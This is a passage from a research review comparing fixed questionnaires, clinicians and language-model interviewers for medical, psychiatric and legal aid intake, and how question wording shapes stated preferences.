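The coverage figures all come from simulated patients, which Bean and colleagues found good reason to distrust. They repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models about the same ten scenarios. They instructed it to use everyday language, reveal no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. Their choices were also too similar. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario made different choices.

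Testing with simulated patients made every chatbot look better and did not show which scenarios cause trouble, so developers who relied on it would have worked on the wrong ones. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming a relevant condition, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

Newer simulations are more careful. Zhu and colleagues check each fact a simulated patient reveals against the medical record, and Deng and colleagues give their patients different personalities so that some are less cooperative. Even so, these simulated patients may not behave like real ones. Deng's private patient disclosed less partly because the researchers wrote the character that way. The 16-point gap shows that models struggle with such a patient, but it doesn't measure how much real people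 hold back.

Hua's result about models giving advice before asking questions comes from their first replies, when the simulated patient had sent only one message, so a more realistic patient would have made no difference. Realism matters when testing whether a question brings out the right fact, because that depends on how real people understand the question and what they choose to say.

This makes SymptomAI the most useful of these studies for comparing ways of questioning, despite its older model and incomplete follow-up. Google Research has also had AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, take histories from real patients before primary care appointments. Every patient in that study used the same system, so the results can show whether such interviews are practical but not whether another way of asking would have brought out more. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI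 in real-world virtual care*, Google Research announced a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare company. A trial like that would have to assign patients to different ways of questioning and count the serious conditions each one missed to find out how much a fixed list adds.

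## Psychiatric intake: a fixed form, a clinician and an adaptive interviewer

Psychiatric diagnosis depends heavily on what patients say about themselves, so it matters how clinicians question them. *Does method matter?* (Kvig and Nilssen, 2023) recounts a well-known comparison which found that American and British clinicians had very different diagnostic habits. Reformers such as the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer wanted to standardize both the criteria for each disorder and the questions that test them. The American Psychiatric Association published the criteria in 1980, in the third edition of its manual of mental disorders, the DSM. In 1983 Spitzer and his colleagues began work on a matching interview, the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID).

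A SCID interview opens with the Overview, a free conversation in which patients describe how their present illness developed (First, Williams and colleagues, 2015, *User's Guide for the SCID-5-RV*). The interviewer then works through modules, each on a group of disorders such as anxiety or substance use. The questions follow the DSM's criteria in a set order, and patients can answer most of them with a yes or no. If an answer is unclear, the interviewer probes further. If the patient lacks an essential symptom, the interviewer skips the remaining questions about that disorder. For example, someone who reports neither low mood nor a loss of interest gets no more questions about a current depressive episode. The full research version covers 63 diagnoses and takes 90 minutes on average, according to *Rapid and Accurate Behavioral Health Diagnostic Screening*.

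First and colleagues call the SCID semistructured, but the fixed wording and order of its main questions make it closer to a structured interview.

### One practice, before and after

In the 1990s an outpatient practice in Rhode Island switched from unstructured interviews to the SCID. *Psychiatric diagnosis in clinical practice* (Zimmerman and Mattia, 1999) compared 500 patients seen before the change with 500 seen after it. More than a third of the SCID group received three or more diagnoses, while fewer than 10% of the earlier group did. Fifteen disorders were more common in the SCID group, although the two groups had scored similarly on symptom questionnaires.

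The gap was even wider for borderline personality disorder, a lasting pattern of unstable moods and relationships. *Differences Between Clinical and Research Practices in Diagnosing Borderline Personality Disorder* reports that clinicians at the same practice identified it in 2 of 500 patients (0.4%) after unstructured interviews, while a structured interview identified it in 59 of 409 (14.4%). When psychiatrists saw the structured interview's results before making their own assessment, they were free to disagree with them, and they recorded the disorder for 36 of 392 patients (9.2%). Nine of those entries only listed it as something to rule out, so the rate of firm diagnoses was 6.9%, still many times the rate after unstructured interviews.

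The practice didn't assign patients to the two methods at random. More importantly, patients in the second group had two interviews, a long one with a trained rater and another with a psychiatrist, so some of the extra diagnoses may have come from the extra time. The borderline study itself suggests that clinicians may mainly need longer to do a thorough assessment. A fairer test would have given the unstructured interviewers as much time.

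### Whether more diagnoses means more accurate ones

The psychologist Westen had already objected in 1997 that clinicians recognize personality disorders from the stories patients tell during treatment and how they behave in sessions, not by asking direct questions. He also complained that research interviews produce several diagnoses per patient without showing which ones matter. The Rhode Island researchers replied that clinicians may simply stop looking once they have explained the main complaint. Counting diagnoses can't settle this, because the SCID would produce more of them under either explanation.

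Kvig and Nilssen checked SCID diagnoses against those agreed on by a panel of experienced clinicians. At a Norwegian hospital unit for psychosis, a social worker trained in the SCID interviewed 55 patients on their first admission. The panel separately diagnosed each patient using several interviews, medical records and information from relatives. The two methods gave the same main diagnosis for only 40% of the patients. Given how often each method used each diagnosis, chance alone would have produced about 24% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.21, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The SCID missed 24 of the 44 patients whom the panel placed on the schizophrenia spectrum. It also gave 27 of the 55 patients at least two diagnoses besides the main one.

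Kvig and Nilssen think the questions made it too easy for patients to hide symptoms, because a yes so obviously meant illness. Some patients may also not have recognized their own experience in the wording. One question asks whether someone else is putting thoughts in the patient's head. A patient whose thoughts feel alien, but who doesn't think anyone put them there, could honestly say no. This is a complicated mapping, like the floor lamp in the furniture question, but a wrong answer here can do much more harm.

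The comparison favored the panel because it had far more information than one social worker with a script. The panel's clinicians talked freely with patients but had to score every item on a long checklist, so their interviews weren't fully unstructured. The study is good evidence against basing a diagnosis on a scripted interview alone, at least for patients with psychosis, but it doesn't show that clinicians would do better without a checklist.

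As with surveys, interviewers can agree on an answer that is wrong. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites tests of the current SCID in which agreement between pairs of interviewers usually had a kappa above 0.75, but both interviewers can be wrong about a patient who hides his symptoms.

Two randomized trials tested whether clinicians use the results of standardized assessments. In *Impact of Structured Clinical Interviews on Physicians' Practices*, psychiatrists at two public clinics received SCID results, collected by nurses, for 158 new patients but not for another 138. When they had the results, they were more likely to change the diagnosis and the type of medication. The study concludes that the diagnoses became more accurate, but this is true only if the SCID was right, because the changes brought the diagnoses closer to the SCID results.

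The other trial found no effect. Sayal, Wyatt and colleagues, in *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a STAndardised DIagnostic Assessment*, randomized 1,225 children and teenagers referred to English mental health services. Half were asked to fill in an online diagnostic questionnaire, and their clinicians could read a report of the results. Within a year, clinicians had diagnosed an emotional disorder in 11% of this group and 12% of the others. Nobody recorded whether the clinicians opened the reports, and clinicians in these services often avoid making formal diagnoses. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of attaching a report to a patient's file than about how well the questions work.

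### Length and rapport

*Structured Diagnostic Interviews in Psychotherapy Training* (Palmer, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that licensed psychotherapists in one survey used structured interviews with only 15% of their patients. Common reasons were that the interviews take too long, might harm the relationship with the patient and are less useful than the therapist's own judgment.

Palmer and colleagues asked 233 German trainees about the same objections. On a nine-point scale, the trainees gave an average of 6.7 to the statement that structured interviews take too long, but only 3.7 to the statement that they disturb the relationship. They guessed that patients would rate their satisfaction at 56 out of 100. Suppiger, In-Albon and colleagues (2009) studied 183 interviews in *Acceptance of structured diagnostic interviews for mental disorders* and found that patients' average rating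 was about 87.

The worry about rapport therefore looks exaggerated, at least when certified interviewers ask the questions, as they did in that study. The worry about length is more serious, since few clinics can spare 90 minutes before discussing treatment. *Diagnosis of Nonpsychotic Patients in Community Clinics* points out another limitation, that structured diagnostic interviews don't cover patients' relationships with other people, which matter for treatment.

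### Choosing each question from a bank

A shorter interview needs well-chosen questions. In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of choosing them at Johns Hopkins University. They took 812 items from a large psychiatry department's intake material and cut them to 655 usable questions. Each interviewer could ask 20 of these to find out ten yes/no facts about a simulated patient. Clinicians had advised the team to keep to vetted questions because a language model that writes its own might ask something unsafe or misleading.

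Gui and colleagues call a way of choosing questions a policy, written π. At each turn, the policy picks the next question in light of the conversation so far. The aim is to find the policy that achieves

max over π of E[ (1/K) × Σₖ 1{π(fₖ) = fₖ} ]

Here K is the number of facts (ten), fₖ is the true answer for fact k, and π(fₖ) is the answer recovered from the finished interview. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over many interviews. So the best policy gets the largest share of the ten facts right, on average, within 20 questions. If an interview gets eight facts right and one wrong, and never covers the tenth, its accuracy is 80% and its coverage is 90%.

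This formula gives every fact the same weight. If suicidal thoughts and smoking were both on the list, missing either would lower the score by a tenth. A clinic could replace 1/K with a larger weight for facts that call for urgent action.

The random policy drew questions from the bank at random. The fixed form covered the main problem and the risk of suicide first, then psychiatric history, medical history and social circumstances. The adaptive policy used GPT-4o to choose each question. At each turn, the model received 40 randomly drawn questions, the conversation so far and a list of the facts still missing, and it picked the question most likely to reveal something new.

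| Policy | Accuracy, all interviews | Accuracy, guarded and terse patients | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.7% | 26.5% | 645 |
| Fixed form | 84.8% | 59.5% | 490 |
| Adaptive | 95.4% | 89.0% | 590 |

The fixed form gained 33 points over random questions and adaptation added another 11, so most of the improvement came from having a sensible list. When an interview brought out a fact, GPT-4o, which also scored the transcripts, recorded it correctly at least 98% of the time under every policy, so nearly all the errors were facts that never came out.

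### Why the form fell behind

Each simulated patient appeared in five versions. One kept the patient's natural style, and the other four made the patient either forthcoming or guarded and either talkative or terse. The form scored 92% to 93% with the natural and forthcoming versions. Its score fell sharply only when the patient was both guarded and terse. A guarded but talkative patient often let facts slip while discussing something else.

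The form had one question per topic. Suppose a patient is asked about past treatment and replies, "I've talked to people." The form moves on to medical history without establishing whether those people were therapists or friends. Because past treatment would still be missing, the adaptive policy could select another question about it, such as whether the patient had ever taken medication for their mood. It couldn't repeat a question word for word, but the question bank had several on many topics. The form's designers had removed these near-duplicates to save turns, which made sense for patients who answer the first time.

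How much adaptation helps therefore depends on how many patients are guarded and terse. With the other four versions, the form averaged 91% and the adaptive policy 97%, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 29.5 points for guarded, terse patients. If a share *g* of patients is guarded and terse, the overall gap is 5.9 + 23.6*g* points. In the benchmark *g* was one fifth, which gives the 10.6 points that Gui and colleagues report. The gap would be about 7 points if *g* were one in twenty and about 18 if *g* were one half.

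These figures overstate the adaptive policy's advantage, though. The researchers had instructed guarded patients to hold back at first and open up if asked again, so a form without follow-up questions was bound to do badly. Real guarded patients may not open up, or may trust the interviewer less after a second attempt. The form was also more rigid than the SCID, whose interviewers can probe an unclear answer. Adding the rule "if the answer is unclear, ask once more" might have closed much of the gap, but nobody tested it.

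The adaptive policy also had a list of the facts still missing. The form's designers knew the ten facts too, and favored questions that matched them, but the form couldn't track which ones it had already collected. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the model's judgment from the benefit of a running checklist. That would have required testing an adaptive policy without the list, or a simple program that kept asking about whatever was missing. Giving a model such a list is reasonable in practice. It combines the two approaches, since clinicians choose the topics and wording in advance and the model chooses the order during the interview.

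The random draw of 40 questions can leave out urgent topics. If ten of the 655 questions were about suicide, for instance, the draw on a given turn would have only a 47% chance of including any of them. The form avoids this problem because its opening is fixed.

All 300 interviews used only four simulated patients, played by the same family of models that chose the questions and scored the answers. The adaptive policy did best with each of the four, which makes the ranking more credible. But the percentages are no guide to results in a real clinic, because simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly in Bean and colleagues' trial.

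### Six clinicians and a model

Gui and colleagues had no human interviewers for comparison. In September 2026, a Johns Hopkins team that included Gui added clinicians as interviewers in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Six psychiatrists and psychologists each interviewed one of two simulated patients by typed chat for about 20 minutes. GPT-4o interviewed the same two patients ten times in total, using about as many messages as the clinicians had on average. The ten facts to find covered family history, past treatment, home and work life, and the use of alcohol and other substances.

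| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a true answer of "yes" that came out | 7 of 18 | 22 of 25 |
| Topics nobody raised that still received an answer | 5 of 18 | 21 of 37 |
| Interviews that identified the patient's safety concern | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Of those, interviews that also brought out important detail | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

The gap in the first row is hard to attribute to chance, even in such a small sample. If each fact counts as a separate trial, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 20% to 61% for the clinicians and 70% to 96% for GPT-4o. The true uncertainty is greater, because facts from the same interview aren't independent and only six clinicians took part. The clinicians also had much less time than usual, since intake interviews at Johns Hopkins routinely last more than an hour.

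The second row covers guesses, all of which were "no". Nearly all were right, because most patients don't have most of the problems on a list. That makes guessing look like good interviewing. Over all ten facts, GPT-4o's interviews scored 74% for accuracy and the clinicians' scored 50%. Without the correct guesses, the scores fall to about 54% and 42%, which halves the gap. A guessed "no" is also dangerous, like recording the pension of Dana's mother as zero because nobody mentioned it. Whoever reads the record later can't tell that the question never came up.

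It is less clear who made the guesses. Shi and colleagues attribute them to the interviewers, but also say that GPT-4o filled in the form from both sets of transcripts to keep the comparison consistent. If so, GPT-4o may have made the five guesses in the clinicians' column when it read their interviews. The clinicians' own forms agreed with GPT-4o's version on 87% of the facts.

In six of GPT-4o's ten interviews, the patient disclosed the safety concern and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it, which a count of facts doesn't capture. One patient said they got tired of everything sometimes but weren't going to do anything, and the model asked about their concentration. When the same patient gave a clinician a similar answer, the clinician stayed on the subject for six turns, moving from the patient's outlook to hopelessness and finally to whether the patient had the means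 to harm themselves.

Those six questions made up more than a fifth of the average clinician's messages but added nothing to their coverage of the ten facts, so the clinicians' low coverage may partly reflect a sensible decision about what mattered most. Across all the interviews, GPT-4o found and explored the concern in 3 of 10, and the clinicians in 2 of 6, so neither did well. A newer model might follow up better, but Shi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which Johns Hopkins staff can use securely with patient information.

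Clinicians also got information without asking questions. About 9% of their messages contained no question, whereas every message from GPT-4o had one. One clinician remarked that the patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient revealed more in reply than they had when answering the previous question. A model limited to Gui's bank could not have made that remark, because the bank holds only questions.

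## Legal aid intake: guided interviews and free-text accounts

A legal aid office, which gives free help to people who can't afford a lawyer, uses the intake interview to decide whether to take an applicant on, whereas a psychiatric clinic has usually agreed to treat a new patient before the interview. Whether the applicant qualifies depends on income, residence, citizenship and type of case. The office also uses the interview to find out what the legal problem is, since applicants may call it by the wrong name.

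Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, recall an applicant who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. No menu of legal problems would have listed that complaint. The new attorney who took her call kept asking questions, learned that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

### One tenant, two jobs

In an invented case, Carla rents an apartment in Kansas City, Missouri, with her two children. She contacts legal aid because her landlord says she can't keep her dog.

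| Fact | How it comes out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Income, household size, address, citizenship | Script | Decides whether the office may help her |
| Her landlord hasn't gone to court | Script | Affects how urgent the case is |
| The landlord has written that he will throw her out | Her own account | The local office takes tenants at risk of eviction, even before a court case |
| The dog is a support animal | Her own account | The landlord may be discriminating against her because of a disability |
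| A former partner has been threatening her | Neither, unless someone asks | She may need a protective order more urgently than help with the dog |

A script reliably gets Carla's income and citizenship, which she would be unlikely to mention otherwise. But if its options are "eviction", "repairs" and "other", she may well choose "other", because she thinks her problem is about a pet. When she tells the story herself, she mentions the letter and why she has the dog, but she leaves out her former partner because she doesn't see what he has to do with her lease.

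Rules on income and residence are easy to script, but Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) explain in *Getting in the Door* that rules on which cases to take are much harder. These rules can change from week to week as grants start and end, they differ between offices, and they include vague criteria such as how severe a need for repairs is. One Missouri office had 12 separate grounds for accepting a housing case.

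### Interviews that fill in court forms

Many courts and legal aid offices offer guided interviews, which are branching programs that ask questions and put the answers into legal documents. Two common tools for building them are A2J Author and docassemble. With A2J Author, a lawyer or court employee lays out a series of screens and decides which one follows each answer.

Docassemble works backwards from a goal, much as Direct File's fact graph did. The author writes the possible questions in any order and sets an end goal, and the program works out which questions to ask and when, according to docassemble's *What is a docassemble interview?* If the goal is a letter asking Carla's landlord to let her keep the dog, the program needs the landlord's name, so it looks for the question that supplies it. It stores the answer and can use it in later questions and in the letter. If Carla says the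 dog is only a pet, the program can skip the question about a doctor's note.

Guided interviews do seem to make paperwork easier. *Court Form Accessibility*, by Salyzyn and three colleagues, examines guided interviews for family court forms in Ontario. CLEO's summary of the paper reports that they significantly reduced the complexity of filling out the forms, though CLEO developed the interviews itself. Figures on how many people start such an interview and give up are hard to find, but they would be useful, given how many people registered for Direct File but never filed through it.

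Court forms often require a personal account as well as specific facts. In Washington State, people seeking a court order against domestic violence can use a long online questionnaire that produces a personalized set of court papers. *In With the Old* (2026) proposes adding a chat that would draw out the person's account with leading questions, write a draft and ask whether it "seems accurate and complete". The fixed questions would stay, so the chat couldn't cause the applicant to miss a required field. But the web survey on politics and work found that people readily approve a chatbot's summary, and leading questions could introduce wording that isn't the applicant's into a statement that a judge will treat as their own.

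### Screening from the applicant's own words

Steenhuis and Westermann built an intake tool for four Missouri legal aid offices. Ordinary code checks the applicant's location and the other formal requirements. The applicant then describes the problem in free text, and a language model compares it with the office's intake rules, which the researchers copied in unchanged. The model classes the applicant as qualifying or not qualifying, or generates another question, up to a maximum of ten. The process takes about five minutes, and applicants can use it before they join a telephone queue, where the wait may last hours.

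The researchers tested eight models on 16 tenants' stories, each under the rules of three offices, which made 48 cases per model. ChatGPT had drafted the stories and the researchers had reworked them. They scored only the model's first reply. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, gave the expected reply in 39 of the 48 cases. Its F1 score was 0.82. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right, with recall, the share of the cases of that kind that it finds:

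F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For denials, GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.76, which gives an F1 score of 0.84. The overall figure averages the three kinds of reply. Later accounts of the study also mention 84%, but this is the precision of the model's "qualifies" answers alone. One account calls it accuracy, which was actually 81%.

Most of the errors were of the less harmful kind. Across all eight models, there were 83 unnecessary follow-up questions and 49 wrong acceptances, but only 3 wrong denials out of 184 chances to make one. A wrong acceptance makes the applicant wait on the phone, while a wrong denial could stop an eligible tenant from calling. The researchers had instructed the models to avoid wrong denials, though, and most models did so by rarely denying anyone. The seven models other than GPT-4-turbo recognized between 28% and 64%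 of the ineligible cases. A tool that never turns anyone away is safe but doesn't shorten the queue, so GPT-4-turbo's result is more useful, with 19 of its 20 denials correct.

GPT-4-turbo's mistakes included overlooking a $300 minimum for deposit disputes and failing to connect a support animal with disability discrimination. The researchers had expected a denial for a Kansas City tenant with a support animal and an angry letter. They realized that they had misread the rule when the model's response was a question about whether the landlord had filed for eviction, which would probably have been a useful question for Carla too.

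These stories contained most of what the model needed. To test its questioning, the researchers played 11 more tenants who gave out information a little at a time. A managing attorney at one of the offices judged the result correct in eight conversations but found that the model had missed useful questions in seven. She still gave the tool full marks for satisfaction. She may have wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the tenant, whereas the tool only had to decide whether the tenant should call. All of the models are now old, and a current one would probably apply the rules better. It is less certain that it would ask better questions, because general ability did little to predict history-taking among the medical chatbots.

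### Finding the problem behind the request

Goodson and Lu (2023), in *Intention and Context Elicitation with Large Language Models*, objected that chatbots give an immediate "best guess" instead of finding out what the client wants. Their prototype uses instructions and examples to make a model ask broad questions about the client's intention and specific questions about circumstances such as location and the terms of a lease.

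Goodson and Lu (2024) did not test their prototype against an ordinary chatbot. *Transforming Legal Aid with AI* lists such experiments as a next step, so it gives no accuracy figure. Its main example is Lucy, a fictional tenant in San Jose whose landlord says too many people live in her home. She asks how to stop her family from being evicted. The prototype collects the facts that she lives in California and has a signed lease, which lets it give a more precise answer. It also identifies her goal as avoiding eviction, but she had said so in her first message, so the example shows a model collecting circumstances rather than uncovering an unstated goal.

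Steenhuis and Harvey measured whether follow-up questions bring out a fact that changes the legal category. They studied FETCH, a classifier that the Oregon State Bar uses to match people with lawyers. With help from a language model, they wrote 200 short requests, each with a hidden fact. For example, someone says they hurt their knee but doesn't mention that it happened while they were stocking shelves at work. If the hidden fact was a relevant answer to a question FETCH asked, the researchers supplied it and had FETCH classify the request again.

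FETCH asked such a question in 138 of the 200 cases (69%), but the results varied greatly by topic.

| What the hidden fact helped to decide | A question brought it out | Right category afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk-driving charge or driver's license case | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Whether the person is the tenant or the landlord | 19 of 20 | 18 of 19 |
| Injury at work or elsewhere | 19 of 20 | 5 of 19 |
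| Criminal case or restraining order | 19 of 20 | 3 of 19 |
| Employment dispute or state agency hearing | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Whether a family case involves domestic violence | 2 of 20 | 2 of 2 |

In the injury cases, FETCH nearly always asked how the injury happened but then often chose the wrong category. In the domestic violence cases, the main problem was instead that it almost never asked about the violence. It used that information correctly both times it had it. Across all topics, FETCH asked the right question and reached the right category in 90 of the 200 cases.

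Real applicants would probably disclose less than the test assumes, because someone who fears a partner may not answer a relevant question fully and truthfully. Even so, asking about violence gives them a chance to disclose it. Steenhuis and Harvey point to expert advice that intake workers should ask about violence in every family case, and they suggest adding fixed sets of screening questions for such topics. The reason is the same as for asking every patient about diabetes. Carla's silence about her former partner shows why the questions may belong in housing intake too. An unexpected question about violence can be distressing, so the wording needs care.

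Getting a model to ask good questions was also harder than getting it to classify. After the researchers rewrote the instructions for FETCH's inexpensive models, the share of question sets that passed an automated test rose from 83% to 90%. But GPT-5-nano, the model that scored the test, had also helped write the questions and may have scored its own too highly. An experienced attorney who compared two rewritten versions preferred the earlier one, by 79 to 64, and said she usually liked neither. Bar staff complained that some questions asked for things the applicant had already said. The staff were much happier after the researchers switched to GPT-5, a more capable model. The researchers expected the switch to add about $300 a year to the Bar's costs.

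### What legal aid organizations have put into use

The pressure to automate intake comes from high call volumes. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way* describes a Virginia service where seven paralegals and two attorneys handle about 18,000 calls a year and callers wait up to two hours. The service is piloting an AI that listens to callers describe their problem and recommends where to send them. On its *Lawyer Referral Service* page, the Oregon State Bar now offers its AI tool to the public and promises a match in three to four minutes.

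Missouri's screening tool went live in early 2025 as an optional step that costs about five cents per use (Stanford Legal Design Lab, *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?*). It predicts the office's decision but doesn't reject anyone, so applicants can still call. Mid-Missouri Legal Services later began a small trial of free-text intake in which people can correct the AI's reading of their problem. If the system filed Carla's case under pets, she could correct it, provided she knew the category was wrong.

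Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes another project, in which Stanford students and the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino built a prototype that aimed to handle all of intake in one chat. Fixed questions covered eligibility, and a model then asked about the tenant's story. Early versions omitted questions about court papers and hearing dates, so the students added instructions until the model covered them every time, which made the free part of the interview more scripted.

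The prototype agreed with human experts on eligibility in about 90% of 16 invented cases. With so few cases, changing two answers would shift that figure by more than 12 points. It nearly always found the main problem but sometimes missed a second one, such as mold in the home of a tenant facing eviction. Missing the mold could matter a great deal, because bad conditions may give the tenant a claim against the landlord. Interviews took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with about 15 by phone, but the users were testers, not tenants who needed help.

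Most measurements from services in real use are of speed. According to Xira, a third-party website, one employee at Legal Aid of North Carolina can review 75 to 100 online applications a day, whereas an intake specialist used to handle 20 to 35 by phone. Part of the gain presumably comes from applicants typing in their own information, and the figures don't measure whether the office now accepts the right people.

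The best evidence on quality in real use comes from a court chatbot that gives information but doesn't screen people. Researchers at Duke University rated its answers in 1,462 sessions with people in Nevada who had family law questions. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that about 46% of the answers were correct and included a next step the person could take, and 1% could have caused harm if followed. A comparable audit of an intake tool would follow up with people the tool had discouraged and check how many the legal aid office would have accepted.

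### Where asking and sorting become legal advice

Legal intake tools have to avoid giving legal advice, a problem that tax and medical questionnaires face in a different form. In the United States, only licensed lawyers may give such advice, and states prohibit the "unauthorized practice of law" by anyone else. A non-lawyer may give general information but may not apply the law to someone's particular situation. A tool may tell Carla that federal law protects some tenants with support animals. If it tells her that her landlord is breaking that law and drafts her reply, it has probably given advice. Telling her that she seems to qualify for free help is safer, because that applies the office's own rules, not the law on her tenancy.

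The prohibition also applies to scripts. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that a federal court found in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and similar documents, practiced law. Texas then changed its statute to exempt software that carries a disclaimer. Scripts are attractive because a lawyer can read every question and every possible result before the public sees them, which nobody can do with a free conversation. Steenhuis and Westermann's model at first generated advice that tenants work things out with their landlords, and the researchers had to change its instructions to stop this. The San Bernardino team considered a tool that would look for legal defenses in a tenant's story, but chose plain intake instead, partly because finding defenses came too close to advice.

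Yet the rule restricts what a tool does with the answers far more than what it asks. The San Bernardino chatbot works within this rule by asking Carla openly about her situation but declining to advise her. Its summary can flag a possible disability defense for the office's lawyers to review, though telling Carla the same thing would be advice. The lawyers remain responsible for the arrangement. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that a 2026 Oregon State Bar ethics opinion treats the company that supplies an AI intake agent as outside help that the lawyer must supervise.

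General chatbots often give legal advice with no lawyer involved. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court decisions on unauthorized practice into test conversations, ran them on 23 models, and classified 58.4% of the replies as legal advice. This isn't the rate for everyday questions, because they wrote the requests to invite what the courts had forbidden. When the user's message included their location, the rate rose for 21 of the 23 models, typically by about 4 percentage points. This illustrates a problem with having assistants ask more questions, because the more they know about someone's circumstances, the more specific their answers can be, and the law reserves specific answers for lawyers.

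Four attorneys read some of the conversations, which concerned immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. In all three areas, they found that the chatbots failed to ask for facts they needed and gave advice that was often incomplete or misleading and at times dangerous. Clients injured in car accidents tend to mention only broken bones, but some chatbots didn't ask about neurological symptoms. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots recommended bankruptcy or another way to halt it. The foreclosure attorney would have started with the owner's finances and whether a delay would help, perhaps by giving them time to sell the house for more. This evidence is limited to four people's views of 40 conversations. The users' later messages were also fixed in advance, so a chatbot that asked a good question never got an answer, though the attorneys could still see which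 questions it had failed to ask.

They also found that asking too much can be dangerous. One chatbot offered to complete an immigration form and asked whether the user had overstayed a visa or had ever been arrested. Answers given to a chatbot lack the confidentiality that protects what a client tells a lawyer. A fixed script can leave out questions the service doesn't need, but people can write anything in an empty text box. Missouri's tool therefore asks applicants not to include details that identify them.

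Critics of the prohibition argue that it protects lawyers from competition more than it protects the public. About two thirds of people in US civil courts have no lawyer, as Steenhuis and Harvey note, so for many of them the alternative to a chatbot's advice is no advice. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that complaints come more often from lawyers than from consumers, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. But people have missed immigration deadlines and been deported after relying on unlicensed advisers, and they usually can't sue a non-lawyer for malpractice.

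Escher and colleagues see most promise in narrow tools with a straightforward goal and procedure, such as those that help people clear a criminal record. Guided interviews already suit that kind of task. They would work less well for Carla, because she would have to choose between interviews on eviction, discrimination and protective orders before anyone had asked her about the dog.

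## Eliciting preferences: open questions, fixed options and examples

Carla's income is the same whoever asks about it. But she may never have considered whether she wants to stay in her apartment or negotiate a payment to leave. If an intake worker asks, she may work out an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question can affect that answer.

### When the question shapes the answer

Psychologists call preferences that people form while answering "constructed". Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which logically equivalent ways of asking produced different answers. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where they offered players two bets:

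- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24;
- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. But when players named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the second one higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts at stake, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

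The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this finding with an experiment designed around 13 objections to it, but they found the same reversals. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals only in market settings, by repeating the task, giving feedback and heavily penalizing inconsistent answers, none of which usually happens when people ask for help.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment, people compared two road safety programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in a value that would make the two programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the program that saved more lives.

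An assistant could run into the same problem with Dana. If it asks whether she would rather cut her tax bill or keep her mother in the flat, she will probably say the flat, which is the easier choice to justify. If it asks how much a month she would pay to keep her mother there, she will think about money and may name a low figure. Neither answer is obviously her real preference. Asking both ways would at least show whether her answers agree.

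Many preferences are more settled than this. Someone asked whether they like reading about tennis, for example, can probably just remember. Slovic applies the idea that people construct their preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. For those, he adopts the idea of an "adaptive decision maker" from researchers including Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), whose *Behavioral Decision Research* reviews the evidence that people construct their judgments and choices. Such a person might rely on the most prominent feature, or ignore features the options share.

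*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares this kind of measurement to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a "building code" for it that should depend on the purpose. To predict what Dana will do, an interviewer should probably ask in a way that resembles the decision she will face. To help her decide well, the interviewer should also bring up considerations she would otherwise miss.

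### Objectives that people leave out

People miss many of these considerations, even for decisions they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in a decision. The students then ticked whatever was relevant on a master list of about 30 objectives and marked the ones that matched something they had already written. The first two groups considered their choice of business school, which they had already made. The third group was choosing a summer internship at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder partway through.

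| | Relevant objectives | Already on the student's own list | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 full-time students, choice of school | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive students, choice of school | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 students, choice of internship | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every group, the average student had missed more than half of the relevant objectives, including many important ones. In the first group, 71% had left out at least one of their five most important objectives, and 10% had left out the most important one. Those students ranked the objectives immediately, when they could still remember which were their own and might have favored them. The second group ranked theirs about a week later, and 35% had left out their most important objective. The third group rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of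 and 6.8 to the ones they had missed.

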